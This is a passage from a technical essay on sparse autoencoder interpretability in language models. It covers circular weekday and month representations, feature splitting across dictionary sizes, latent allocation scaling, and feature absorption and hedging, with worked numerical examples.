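Whether that works depends on what the table contains. Suppose seven latents each respond to a different day and all days are equally common. No two are active on the same token, so across tokens that name a day, every pair has the same correlation, −1/6, and these correlations contain no information about the order of the days. The order has to come from correlations with other features, such as a "weekend" latent that is active on both Saturday and Sunday, or from a table that counts which words appear near one another in text.

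A complete table would also be much larger than the SAE's decoder matrix. For Mistral 7B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, the decoder matrix contains about 268 million numbers, while the table would need a number for each of about 2.1 billion pairs of latents. Anyone who rejects the matrix as an explanation has little reason to accept the table, and Mendel was unsure whether he could claim to understand a large correlation matrix. The reply succeeds only if a short rule generates the relevant entries in the table.

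Chris Olah's July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* suggests a different answer, because it allows features to have several dimensions. The seven days may then be values of one feature, in which case the angles between them are not interference between separate features. Engels and colleagues, whose earlier draft had helped to start this discussion, agree that the circles they found are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. They restate superposition as the claim that an activation is a sum of many sparse, low-dimensional, irreducible features whose subspaces are almost orthogonal. On this view, features such as days and colours overlap slightly because there are too few dimensions to make all features orthogonal, while the order of the week is part of the day-of-the-week feature itself.

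Olah's example of midnight on Tuesday closely resembles the "very late" experiment, whose result supports his reading. His note is not a worked-out theory, and *Circuits Updates* asks readers to treat its contents like informal remarks at a lab meeting. The note removes the conflict with superposition by placing the order of the days inside a feature, but the shape within that feature still needs an explanation.

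### How a circle can come from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, supply a rule of the kind that the correlation reply needs. They start with word embeddings, which models such as word2vec learn purely from how often words occur near each other. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

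Mᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of the words and Pᵢⱼ is how frequently they occur together. M is positive if the words meet more often than chance would predict. The embeddings consist of the strongest patterns in this table, its leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

If M depends only on how far apart two words are in time, then January and March have the same value as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and prove that when it holds for words evenly spaced on a cycle, the patterns must be sine and cosine waves around the cycle. The slowest pair of waves gives a word at angle θ the coordinates cos θ and sin θ, which place the words on a circle, and faster waves add ripples to it.

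The week makes a small example. Let M be 1 for a day with itself and halve with each day of separation, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The eigenvalue for waves that go round once a week is

1 + 2(0.5 × 0.62 − 0.25 × 0.22 − 0.125 × 0.90) ≈ 1.29

The eigenvalues for two and three waves a week are 0.48 and 0.36. The plane with the circle therefore accounts for about 61 per cent of the variance of the seven embeddings around their average, and the ripples account for the rest. If M had the same value for every pair of different days, all three eigenvalues would be equal and no circle would stand out.

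The halving is invented, but Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrences of months and of historical years fall off roughly exponentially with the distance between them. The shapes they predicted matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of large language models. Their main examples are months, years and US states, so applying their results to weekdays is plausible but less direct.

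To test whether the month circle merely reflects texts that list the months in order, Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from a table of 25,000 words. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the correct order, leaving aside the ambiguous word "May". Other words also contained information about the order, because "ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" more often with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This is good evidence for the reviewer's point that a full table contains the geometry, and it shows that the table's entries for pairs of months are not essential.

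### Whether the circle needs a lack of room

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, explain the same shapes in terms of superposition. They trained small autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. When two features are independent, overlap between their directions only adds noise. But "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passages, so overlap between their directions lets the network use the presence of one as evidence for the other. A network with too few dimensions can therefore save space by overlapping the directions of words that occur together. In these autoencoders, the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they accompany.

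In a simpler experiment with twelve artificial features, correlated as if around a cycle, the researchers varied how much room the network had:

| Dimensions available | Arrangement of the twelve features |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | A circle in the order of the correlations |
| 6 to 10 | Mostly pairs of opposite directions |
| 12 | All at right angles, with no circle |

Here the network overlaps features because it lacks room to keep them separate, and the correlations determine which ones overlap. So, at least when features are correlated, superposition can produce meaningful angles between them, contrary to the view that it predicts only meaningless ones. On real text, too, the circular arrangement of the months disappeared as the autoencoder grew, while Roman numerals stayed in order up to larger sizes. Weight decay, a common training method that discourages large weights, also affects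 the arrangement. It restored clusters of related words that had faded in a larger autoencoder.

Karkada and colleagues' theory, by contrast, predicts that the circle remains even when the embedding has as many dimensions as there are words. The difference comes from the training objective. An autoencoder has to recover each word separately, and orthogonal directions do that perfectly when there are enough dimensions. A word embedding has to reproduce the co-occurrence table, so the directions of January and February must stay similar however many dimensions are available. Language models are trained to predict text, not to recover a list of words, so extra dimensions would not necessarily remove their circles. Mendel's objection still has some force here, since a shortage of dimensions may not be what causes the order.

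Prieto and colleagues also describe a case that correlations can't explain. They trained a network to give the relative direction of pairs of US cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any other two. The network's representations of the cities nevertheless formed a map, from which a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when the researchers kept only the dimensions that encoded the coordinates, and to 22 per cent when they removed only those dimensions.

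Prieto and colleagues distinguish value-coding features, whose coordinates represent values a task needs, from presence-coding features, which record whether something like the word "December" occurs. A network learns a map of these values because its task needs them, and it would do so even without superposition. Small networks form circles for the same reason when they learn modular addition. The weekday circle could involve both kinds of features. Co-occurrence statistics could produce it, but the intermediate positions of "very early" and "very late" suggest that Mistral 7B also treats the time of the week as a value. Prieto and colleagues leave open how to separate the two kinds in large models.

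### Measuring distance along the curve

Even a curve with its points in the right order may have the wrong distances between them. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. Weekdays, for example, have distances of one, two or three days. Their central assumption is that for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance. They prove that lengths along the curve of activations are then proportional to lengths in the feature:

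length on the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the feature

On an ideal weekday circle of radius 1, this factor is 2π/7, so each day takes up about 0.90 units of the curve.

The assumption concerns only nearby values because curves can bend. Modell and colleagues plotted the Mistral 7B weekdays and months in three dimensions and found that the apparent circles weave up and down through the third principal component. They suggest that bending is useful because the next layer begins with linear operations. A linear readout from a flat circle can only rise and fall once a week, so it cannot be high on Saturday and Sunday and equally low on the other five days. Extra dimensions make such a readout possible, but they also mean that the straight-line similarity of distant points can be misleading. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, cosine similarity did not consistently track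 calendar distance between dates far apart, but distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distance.

Modell and colleagues ran this test on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, but did not report it for weekdays. They extracted the points through an SAE, using the method of Engels and colleagues. The years were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between the year and its position along the curve, but recent years were further apart. Distances fitted much better on a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910.

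## What larger dictionaries do to related concepts

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping latents with similar decoder directions. The number of latents in such a group depends partly on dictionary size, which researchers choose before training. A larger dictionary can use more latents for the same concepts, so two inputs that share a latent in a small dictionary may share none in a large one, even though the model's activations for each input are unchanged.

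### One latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues described this process in 2023 and called it feature splitting. One of their examples is base64, a way of writing arbitrary computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to be active on every token of such strings. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, three latents together covered roughly the same tokens. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers worked out what the third had in common after noticing that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces in a row. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

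The letter and digit latents mostly favour the same next tokens, but the digit latent favours digits much less. Bricken and colleagues suspect the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, causes this. It would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so another digit never follows a single-digit token. The split therefore reflects a difference that helps the model predict text, even if few people would think of letters and digits in base64 as separate concepts.

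To see where the new latents lie, the researchers plotted the decoder directions of all three dictionaries on a plane with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together. The base64 latents formed a tight cluster, and so did those for Arabic script. Similar latents had small angles between their directions. After a latent splits, a letter token and a digit token may no longer share one, but the angle between the new latents can still reflect the tokens' similarity.

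The smallest dictionary had three latents for different kinds of technical writing, and some latents in the larger dictionaries overlapped with more than one of them. The splits therefore do not form a family tree. Similarity between two latents can't be measured by tracing them back to the point where they separated, because a latent with two ancestors has no single such point.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would yield an idealised set of features, many of them in clusters of similar features. A smaller dictionary would then give a coarser summary of the same set, so its exact size would matter less than it might seem.

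### New latents, finer latents and combinations

The conjecture implies that a larger dictionary mostly refines what a smaller one already contains. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and two SAEs for Google's open model Gemma 2 2B.

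Their method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They call the latent novel if the reconstruction error falls, because it adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now adds it twice. Such a latent, which they call a reconstruction latent, can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by their highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, they counted latents with a similarity below 0.7 as novel.

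Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE have cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. On tokens where this latent is active, error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere for the smaller SAE and 0.29 higher for the larger one. Leask and colleagues also cite *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which found latents for individual chemical elements in a larger SAE that a smaller one did not have. So a small dictionary can lack a concept altogether, not just represent it more coarsely, and then its code cannot show what that concept resembles.

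Sorting by cosine works only if latents with similar directions also have similar activity. Leask and colleagues compared the two measures for latents from the dictionaries of size 768 and 1,536. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, one measure accounted for 87 per cent of the variance in the other.

This result compares latents across two dictionaries, where a close match is often the same latent learned twice. It does not apply to neighbouring latents within one dictionary. In the idealised week with one latent per day, the directions for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but the two latents are never active on the same token.

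Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they merge them, like the "red triangle" latent described earlier. In Leask and colleagues' illustration, a small dictionary has six latents for three colours and three shapes, and a larger one has nine, one for each coloured shape. If all six underlying directions are orthogonal and equally strong, the effect on similarity is easy to calculate:

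| Blue square compared with blue circle | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in common | "blue" | none |
| Active-set overlap | 0.33 | 0 |
| Cosine between the codes | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cosine between the reconstructions | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the larger dictionary, the code for a blue square is no more similar to the code for a blue circle than to the code for a red triangle.

Leask and colleagues then looked for the missing parts in the decoder directions. They took an SAE with 49,152 latents and trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, to reconstruct the first SAE's decoder directions instead of the network's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It broke the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

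This restores some of the shared units that are lost when concepts are combined, since a latent for another German scientist might share several of these parts. But the parts capture different kinds of similarity. Einstein would also appear similar to unrelated words that begin with E, and the latent for the Android operating system includes a part for Californian cities.

The decomposition is also incomplete, explaining about 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. In a test of its descriptions, the language model GPT-4o-mini used a description of a latent's parts to pick out the latent from five candidates. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

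The parts resembled latents that ordinary SAEs of similar size learn. Replacing each part with its closest match from such an SAE made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The researchers conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. Any similarity score based on shared latents therefore depends on the dictionary size chosen.

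### Geometry across a whole dictionary

These examples concern small families of latents. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for structure at three scales among all the decoder directions of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

At the smallest scale, the researchers looked for parallelograms like the one that man, woman, king and queen roughly form in word embeddings. If the step from Austria to Vienna equals the step from Switzerland to Bern, the two capitals are exactly as far apart as the two countries, and so equally alike by that measure. The researchers also looked for trapezoids, in which the two steps have the same direction but different lengths.

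Their search among decoder directions found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the model's own activations in an early layer and found that directions unrelated to meaning distorted the shapes. In the earliest layer, the main such direction mostly reflected word length, which separates "Switzerland" from shorter names. They removed these directions with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that separate known groups, in this case pairs of words with the same relation. The parallelograms and trapezoids then became much clearer. This improvement shows that the activations contain information about the relation, but the method needed the groups to be supplied in advance. It is not evidence that an SAE's decoder directions form parallelograms unaided.

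At the middle scale, Li and colleagues tested whether latents that are active in the same documents also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 latents were active in each block of 256 tokens. Of their measures of co-occurrence, the best was the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If two latents are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks, they would be expected to share 10 blocks by chance, and phi would be 0. If they share 50 blocks, phi is 0.44.

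Grouping the latents by co-occurrence alone produced clusters called lobes. With two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one mainly for scientific papers. The lobes matched groups based on the cosine similarity of the latents' decoder directions better than shuffled groups did, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier could also predict a latent's lobe from its direction, and did better than a version with random directions by 74 standard deviations.

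These numbers rule out chance, but they do not measure how closely similarity in direction matches similarity in use. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because feature splitting alone would produce neighbouring latents that occur in the same kinds of text. The lobes show that directions preserve broad differences in subject matter, but not whether they preserve much finer ones, such as a robin being more similar to a hawk than to a penguin.

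Block length matters because latents for Monday and Tuesday cannot both be active on a token that names one day, but they can easily both be active within the same 256-token block. Co-occurrence within a block can therefore reveal a relationship that does not show up in the sets of latents active on single tokens.

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured how widely the directions spread along different axes, using the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which give the variance along each axis. The 100 largest eigenvalues fell approximately as a power law, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. They would be roughly equal if the directions were spread evenly along all axes. On these slopes, the widest axis has about nine times the variance of the hundredth at layer 12, and about three times at layers 0 and 24.

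The directions therefore vary more along some axes than others, especially in the middle of the network, so the average cosine between random directions is a poor baseline for judging whether two latents are unusually close. The eigenvalues do not show which concepts are alike, because many different arrangements of the same latents would have the same eigenvalues. Li and colleagues do not explain why the structure forms.

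### How an SAE shares out its latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the growth of a dictionary as a problem of allocation. An SAE has N latents to distribute among the network's features. If feature i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and receives nᵢ latents, the average loss is

L = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

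where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty on feature i. Writing the loss as a separate term for each feature requires that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. The researchers acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions, for example through feature absorption.

In the simplest case, each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength. One latent is enough to represent such a feature, and a second would not help. A dictionary with N latents therefore does best by giving one to each of the N most common features, so a dictionary ten times larger represents ten times as many features.

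An SAE can use many latents to represent a single manifold. Michaud and colleagues showed this by training SAEs with different numbers of latents on points from a circle of radius 1. With more latents, each was active on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling until the circle had dozens of latents.

A larger dictionary can lower the L1 penalty by using more latents to represent the same circle. Suppose n decoder directions are evenly spaced around the circle. A point halfway between two of them needs both latents, and an exact reconstruction has a penalty of λ / cos(180°/n). This is 1.41λ with 4 latents, 1.08λ with 8 and 1.01λ with 24. Each further latent lowers the penalty by less, but if the circle is a very common feature, even a small reduction may lower the average loss more than a first latent for a rare feature would.

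For the general case, the researchers assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that every feature's loss falls as n^−β. A large α means that frequencies fall quickly down the list, and a small β means that extra latents bring slow but persistent improvement. In the best allocation, moving one latent from any feature to another would bring no gain. This gives

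nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, γ is greater than 1 and the most common features take a fixed share of all the latents, however many there are. The last feature found has about one latent. Setting nᵢ to 1 shows that the number of features found, D, grows as

D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the exponent is 0.83, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents learns about 6.8 times as many features, and one with a thousand times as many learns about 316 times as many. In a very large dictionary, the most common feature alone would take up roughly 18 per cent of the latents.

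The total loss would not reveal this, because it falls as a power law in both regimes, as N^−α when the discovery of new concepts keeps pace with the dictionary's growth and as N^−β when it does not. Reconstruction can therefore improve smoothly even when a larger dictionary mostly adds latents to concepts it already covers.

Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature is a manifold and every other feature needs just one latent. They set α to 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, and the remaining 97 million latents all went to the manifold. They solved the allocation problem numerically and did not train an SAE of that size. The simulation also assumes that the manifold's loss never levels off. On a real circle it must, because no point's loss can be lower than it would be with one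 perfectly aligned latent.

The researchers' own training runs provide a stronger counterargument. All points on the circle are the same distance from the origin. When the researchers let that distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss for both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis.

A likely reason is that the encoder compares each latent's input with a fixed threshold, so the width of the arc where a latent is active changes with the radius. On a circle of radius 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.92 is active within about 23 degrees of its direction. At radius 2, the same latent is active within about 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it is never active.

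A circle spans two dimensions, so two latents per dimension gives the four latents "right", "up", "left" and "down" from the second weekday example. With these latents, the code still shows some of the similarity between days. The case where distance varies is more realistic, because real weekday activations vary in intensity.

Michaud and colleagues leave open which regime real SAEs are in, because nobody knows α or β for a real network. They tried to estimate α from how often latents are active in Gemma Scope, Google's published SAEs for its Gemma models. Sorted by frequency, these rates fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpreted as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope should be −(1+α), so these values would make α negative. They also estimated α from how quickly language models improve with size, a method they call highly speculative, which suggests a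 value between 0.07 and 0.34.

They measured β at about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. If both rough estimates held, ten times as many latents would find between 6 times as many features, which would be a considerable problem, and 9.6 times as many, which would hardly matter.

The decoder directions of real SAEs are a more direct check, because latents crowded onto a manifold should point almost the same way. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour was higher than for random directions, but very few of these cosines were close to 1. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine with a neighbour was above 0.97. In the one SAE the researchers examined closely, each of those neighbours was dead, meaning it was never active in over 250 million tokens. In Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, more latents had very close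 neighbours, but these may be duplicates.

This is evidence against extreme crowding on simple shapes. It does not rule out moderate tiling, because the cosine similarity between neighbouring latents evenly spaced on a circle is just under 0.97 for 24 latents and 0.62 for seven.

### What neighbouring latents have in common

Two latents with similar decoder directions may represent separate features that the network itself places close together, as Bricken and colleagues conjecture. They may also represent combinations that share a part, like "blue square" and "blue circle", or adjacent pieces of one continuous feature, like the arcs of the toy circle. The cosine between them means something different in each case, and it can't be used to tell the cases apart.

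The two blue shapes have a cosine of 0.5 because they share one of their two parts. But when an SAE divides a circle among several latents, the cosine between neighbours depends on how finely it divides the circle. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.71 in a ring of eight latents and 0.97 in a ring of 24, although the circle is the same. The higher cosine doesn't show that the concepts in the larger dictionary are more alike. Comparing the reconstructed points is safer, because the distances between them depend much less on how the SAE divides the circle.

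Comparing dictionaries of increasing size can help to tell distinct features from a continuous one. If the features are distinct, splitting should stop once each has its own latent, whereas an SAE can keep dividing a continuous feature as long as this lowers the loss. Testing intermediate inputs also helps, as "very late on Monday" did for the weekdays. When base64 splits into letters and digits, the features look more like distinct ones, because the boundary exists in the text itself.

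If a network treats two concepts as alike, their latents should affect its output in similar ways. Bricken and colleagues suggested that these similar effects are why similar concepts have similar directions. For instance, latents for full stops in different contexts would all make the next token more likely to start with a space and a capital letter.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, provide an indirect test that examines single latents rather than pairs. In Gemma 2 2B, they removed one latent at a time from the reconstruction in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores for all possible next tokens changed. Removing a latent always shifts the reconstruction along the same line, its decoder direction. If that direction determined the effect, the score changes would also point the same way each time.

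Across three kinds of SAE, the researchers selected latents that help determine which country the model assigns to a city. Of the 10,632 latents with enough data, only 25 had effects in one consistent direction. Between 14 and 36 per cent, depending on the SAE, showed some simpler structure, usually a spread over several dimensions. For latents involved in copying, rule-following and translation, the effects had a consistent direction in 3 of 239 cases. Hoang and colleagues point out that a latent that helps copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

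The same latent can have different effects in different contexts, so even identical directions do not guarantee similar effects. This matters most for pieces of a continuous feature, because they are active on different inputs. In the same context and at the same strength, two latents with nearly identical directions would change the activation in nearly the same way, and would usually have similar effects on the output.

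An earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues suggests that comparisons over the whole vocabulary may exaggerate the differences between latents' effects. They matched latents from two one-layer models that differed only in their random starting points. The activations of the two latents for Arabic script correlated at 0.91, but their effects on token scores correlated at only 0.23. For another pair, which responded to the abbreviation of a journal's name, the activations correlated at 0.98 but the effects correlated negatively. Both latents in that pair strongly raised the score of the full stop that comes next, and their effects differed only on implausible tokens. When the researchers weighted the effects by the tokens that actually followed, latents with similar activations generally had similar effects.

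Hoang and colleagues' measure has no such weighting and includes any effect larger than numerical zero. Some of the scatter they found may therefore come from changes that make no practical difference to the output. One could test this directly by removing each of two neighbouring latents in the same contexts and comparing the changes in the tokens the model might plausibly produce.

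## First-letter latents and the missing general feature

When a larger dictionary splits a latent, the general latent may disappear, or it may remain but fail to activate on some inputs it should cover. A "bird" latent might still activate on robins and hawks but not on penguins, because the dictionary now has a separate latent for penguins. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. It is harder to notice than a clean split because the general latent still seems to fit its label on most inputs.

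### A latent for S that misses "short"

Finding such gaps requires knowing when a latent should be active. This is open to dispute for most concepts, so the researchers chose spelling. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe to identify the first letter from the activations for 80 per cent of the words, tested it on the rest, and used it as the reference. If the probe can identify words that start with S, the activation contains that information along a single direction, and a good "starts with S" latent should detect it.

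The latent tested for each letter was the one whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents performed as well as the probe. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents were rarely wrong when active but missed many words starting with their letter. In SAEs with many active latents per token, the letter latents found more of these words but made more false detections.

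In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines false detections and misses into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", a word that the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

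Removing latent 1085, the "short" latent, had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. Removing it had no significant effect once the researchers had deleted the part of its direction that lay along the probe. So the "short" latent contained the information about the S, and the model used it.

### Counting the gaps

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption in four steps:

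1. Find the main latents for a letter. A further latent counts as one of them if adding it to a small probe raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Separate latents for capital and lower-case L both count, so an ordinary split does not register as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. Estimate how much removing each latent would lower the score of the correct letter relative to the other letters. Absorption has occurred if the top latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its cosine with the probe is above 0.025.
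4. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

This measure misses cases where several latents take over together or the main latent stays weakly active, so the researchers consider it an underestimate. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, replaces the removal step with a measure of each latent's contribution along the probe direction, so rates from the two versions are not directly comparable.

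The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates. Rates varied a lot between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

The size of the problem depends heavily on the SAE. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, an unreviewed blog post by kubadvorak, gives an average absorption rate of 3.2 per cent for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents at layer 12. The rate was 1.0 per cent with 445 active latents per token and 12.7 per cent with 22. At the same layer, Bussmann and colleagues measured 49 per cent for a BatchTopK SAE with 40 active latents. The SAEs were of different types and the measurements may have differed too, so the gap between the two sources can't be attributed to sparsity alone.

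### Why sparsity rewards a gap

Suppose penguins are the only swimmers in the training data, so "swims" never occurs without "bird". A single "penguin" latent with direction (bird + swims)/√2 and activation √2 lowers the penalty for a penguin from 2λ to about 1.41λ, just as the "red triangle" latent did for a red triangle.

Absorption is even more efficient than merging colours with shapes. Red things can have other shapes, so a dictionary that merges the two needs extra latents for the other combinations. But "swims" never occurs alone, so the "penguin" latent can replace it without making the dictionary larger.

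For this to work, the "bird" latent has to be inactive on penguins, or the reconstruction would contain too much "bird". This is possible because a latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ. If the "bird" latent's encoder direction is bird − swims, its activation is 1 for a robin and 1 − 1 = 0 for a penguin. Its decoder direction is still purely "bird", so looking at that direction doesn't reveal that the latent misses penguins.

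Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption pays even in small steps. Let δ be the share of "bird" that the "penguin" latent takes over, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, and with decoder directions of length 1, the penalty for a penguin is

λ(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

The penalty falls steadily from 2λ at δ = 0 through 1.62λ at δ = 0.5 to 1.41λ at δ = 1. In the original proof, the absorbing direction can grow longer than 1, which lowers the penalty at δ = 1 to λ. The incentive for absorption is therefore weaker when the length is fixed at 1, but it remains.

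Training on artificial data had the predicted result. An SAE with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the general latent stopped firing in those cases, and the specific latent absorbed the general feature's direction. The same happened in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty but limits the number of active latents. Absorption leaves one more latent that the SAE can use to reconstruct something else.

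Absorption can also be partial. In a further experiment, the strength of the general feature varied between inputs. When the general feature had strength 1 and the specific feature was absent, the general latent had the value 1. When the specific feature was present, the general latent's value was 0.22 with the general feature at strength 1, 0.12 at strength 0.9, and 0 at strength 0.75. A low value on a "bird" latent may therefore mean that another latent encodes most of the bird feature, even if the network represents the animal as fully bird-like.

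### The penguin leaves the birds

The robin's code still contains "bird", "flies" and "small" at 1 each, as in the earlier bird example. The penguin's code now contains only "penguin", at 1.41. The two codes share no latent, so the shared term in their inner product is 0. The "penguin" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with "bird", so the angle term is 1 × 1.41 × 0.71 = 1. The shared "bird" latent used to contribute the same amount, so the reconstructions are as similar as before.

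| Robin compared with | Codes before absorption | Codes after absorption | Reconstructions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Penguin | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| A truck, with no features in common | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penguin's code is now as different from a robin's as a truck's is. The similarity between penguin and robin remains only in the decoder, and recovering it requires comparing the directions of different latents.

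Absorption can also make similarity scores match human judgements for reasons unrelated to typicality. Before absorption, the code for the word "bird" was closer to the penguin (0.71) than to the robin (0.58), contrary to human judgement. After absorption, the penguin scores 0, and the robin ranks as the more typical bird. If the dictionary had instead given robins a latent that absorbed "bird", the robin would have scored 0. Which birds score 0 depends on which ones have latents of their own, so agreement between shared latents and human typicality ratings could partly reflect absorption.

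Bussmann and colleagues found a real case involving meaning when they trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model of children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent was active on words such as "she" and "girl" and on female names, including "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent was not active on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents, so it no longer represented the similarity between "Lily" and other girls' names.

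Such examples are scarce. As kubadvorak points out, nearly everything known about absorption comes from first-letter spelling. That is beginning to change with *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which extends the test to families of concepts.

### Hedging, the opposite error

Absorption grows with width, so a smaller dictionary reduces it, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different problem with small dictionaries. If an SAE has too few latents to give each feature its own, the latent for one feature also takes on part of a correlated feature. This happens because reconstructing both features imperfectly gives a smaller squared error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other.

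They showed this with a single latent and two orthogonal features. The first feature occurred on a quarter of inputs, and the second occurred only on a fifth of those. The latent learned mainly the first feature, but it also contained about a quarter as much of the second. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent contained a negative amount of the second. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help in either case, because the mixture didn't make the latent active more often.

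| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Worse in | Wide dictionaries | Narrow dictionaries |
| Condition | One feature implies the other | The features are correlated |
| Effect on codes | Related inputs lose a shared latent | Inputs that differ may share a single mixed latent |

In the bird example, hedging exaggerates similarity. If a tiny dictionary has only a "bird" latent, robin and penguin both activate it and nothing else, so their codes have a cosine of 1. If the latent is also tilted towards "flies" as strongly as in the experiment, its value is about 1.21 for the robin and 0.97 for the penguin. This difference comes entirely from flying, since the network represents "bird" equally strongly in both, but it could be mistaken for a measure of typicality.

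To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and compared how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones with how far they shifted along random ones. Without hedging, the old directions should not shift toward the new ones, because they would contain nothing that belongs to the new latents. The effect was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer but was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested, so no choice of width avoids both errors.

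### Keeping the general latent

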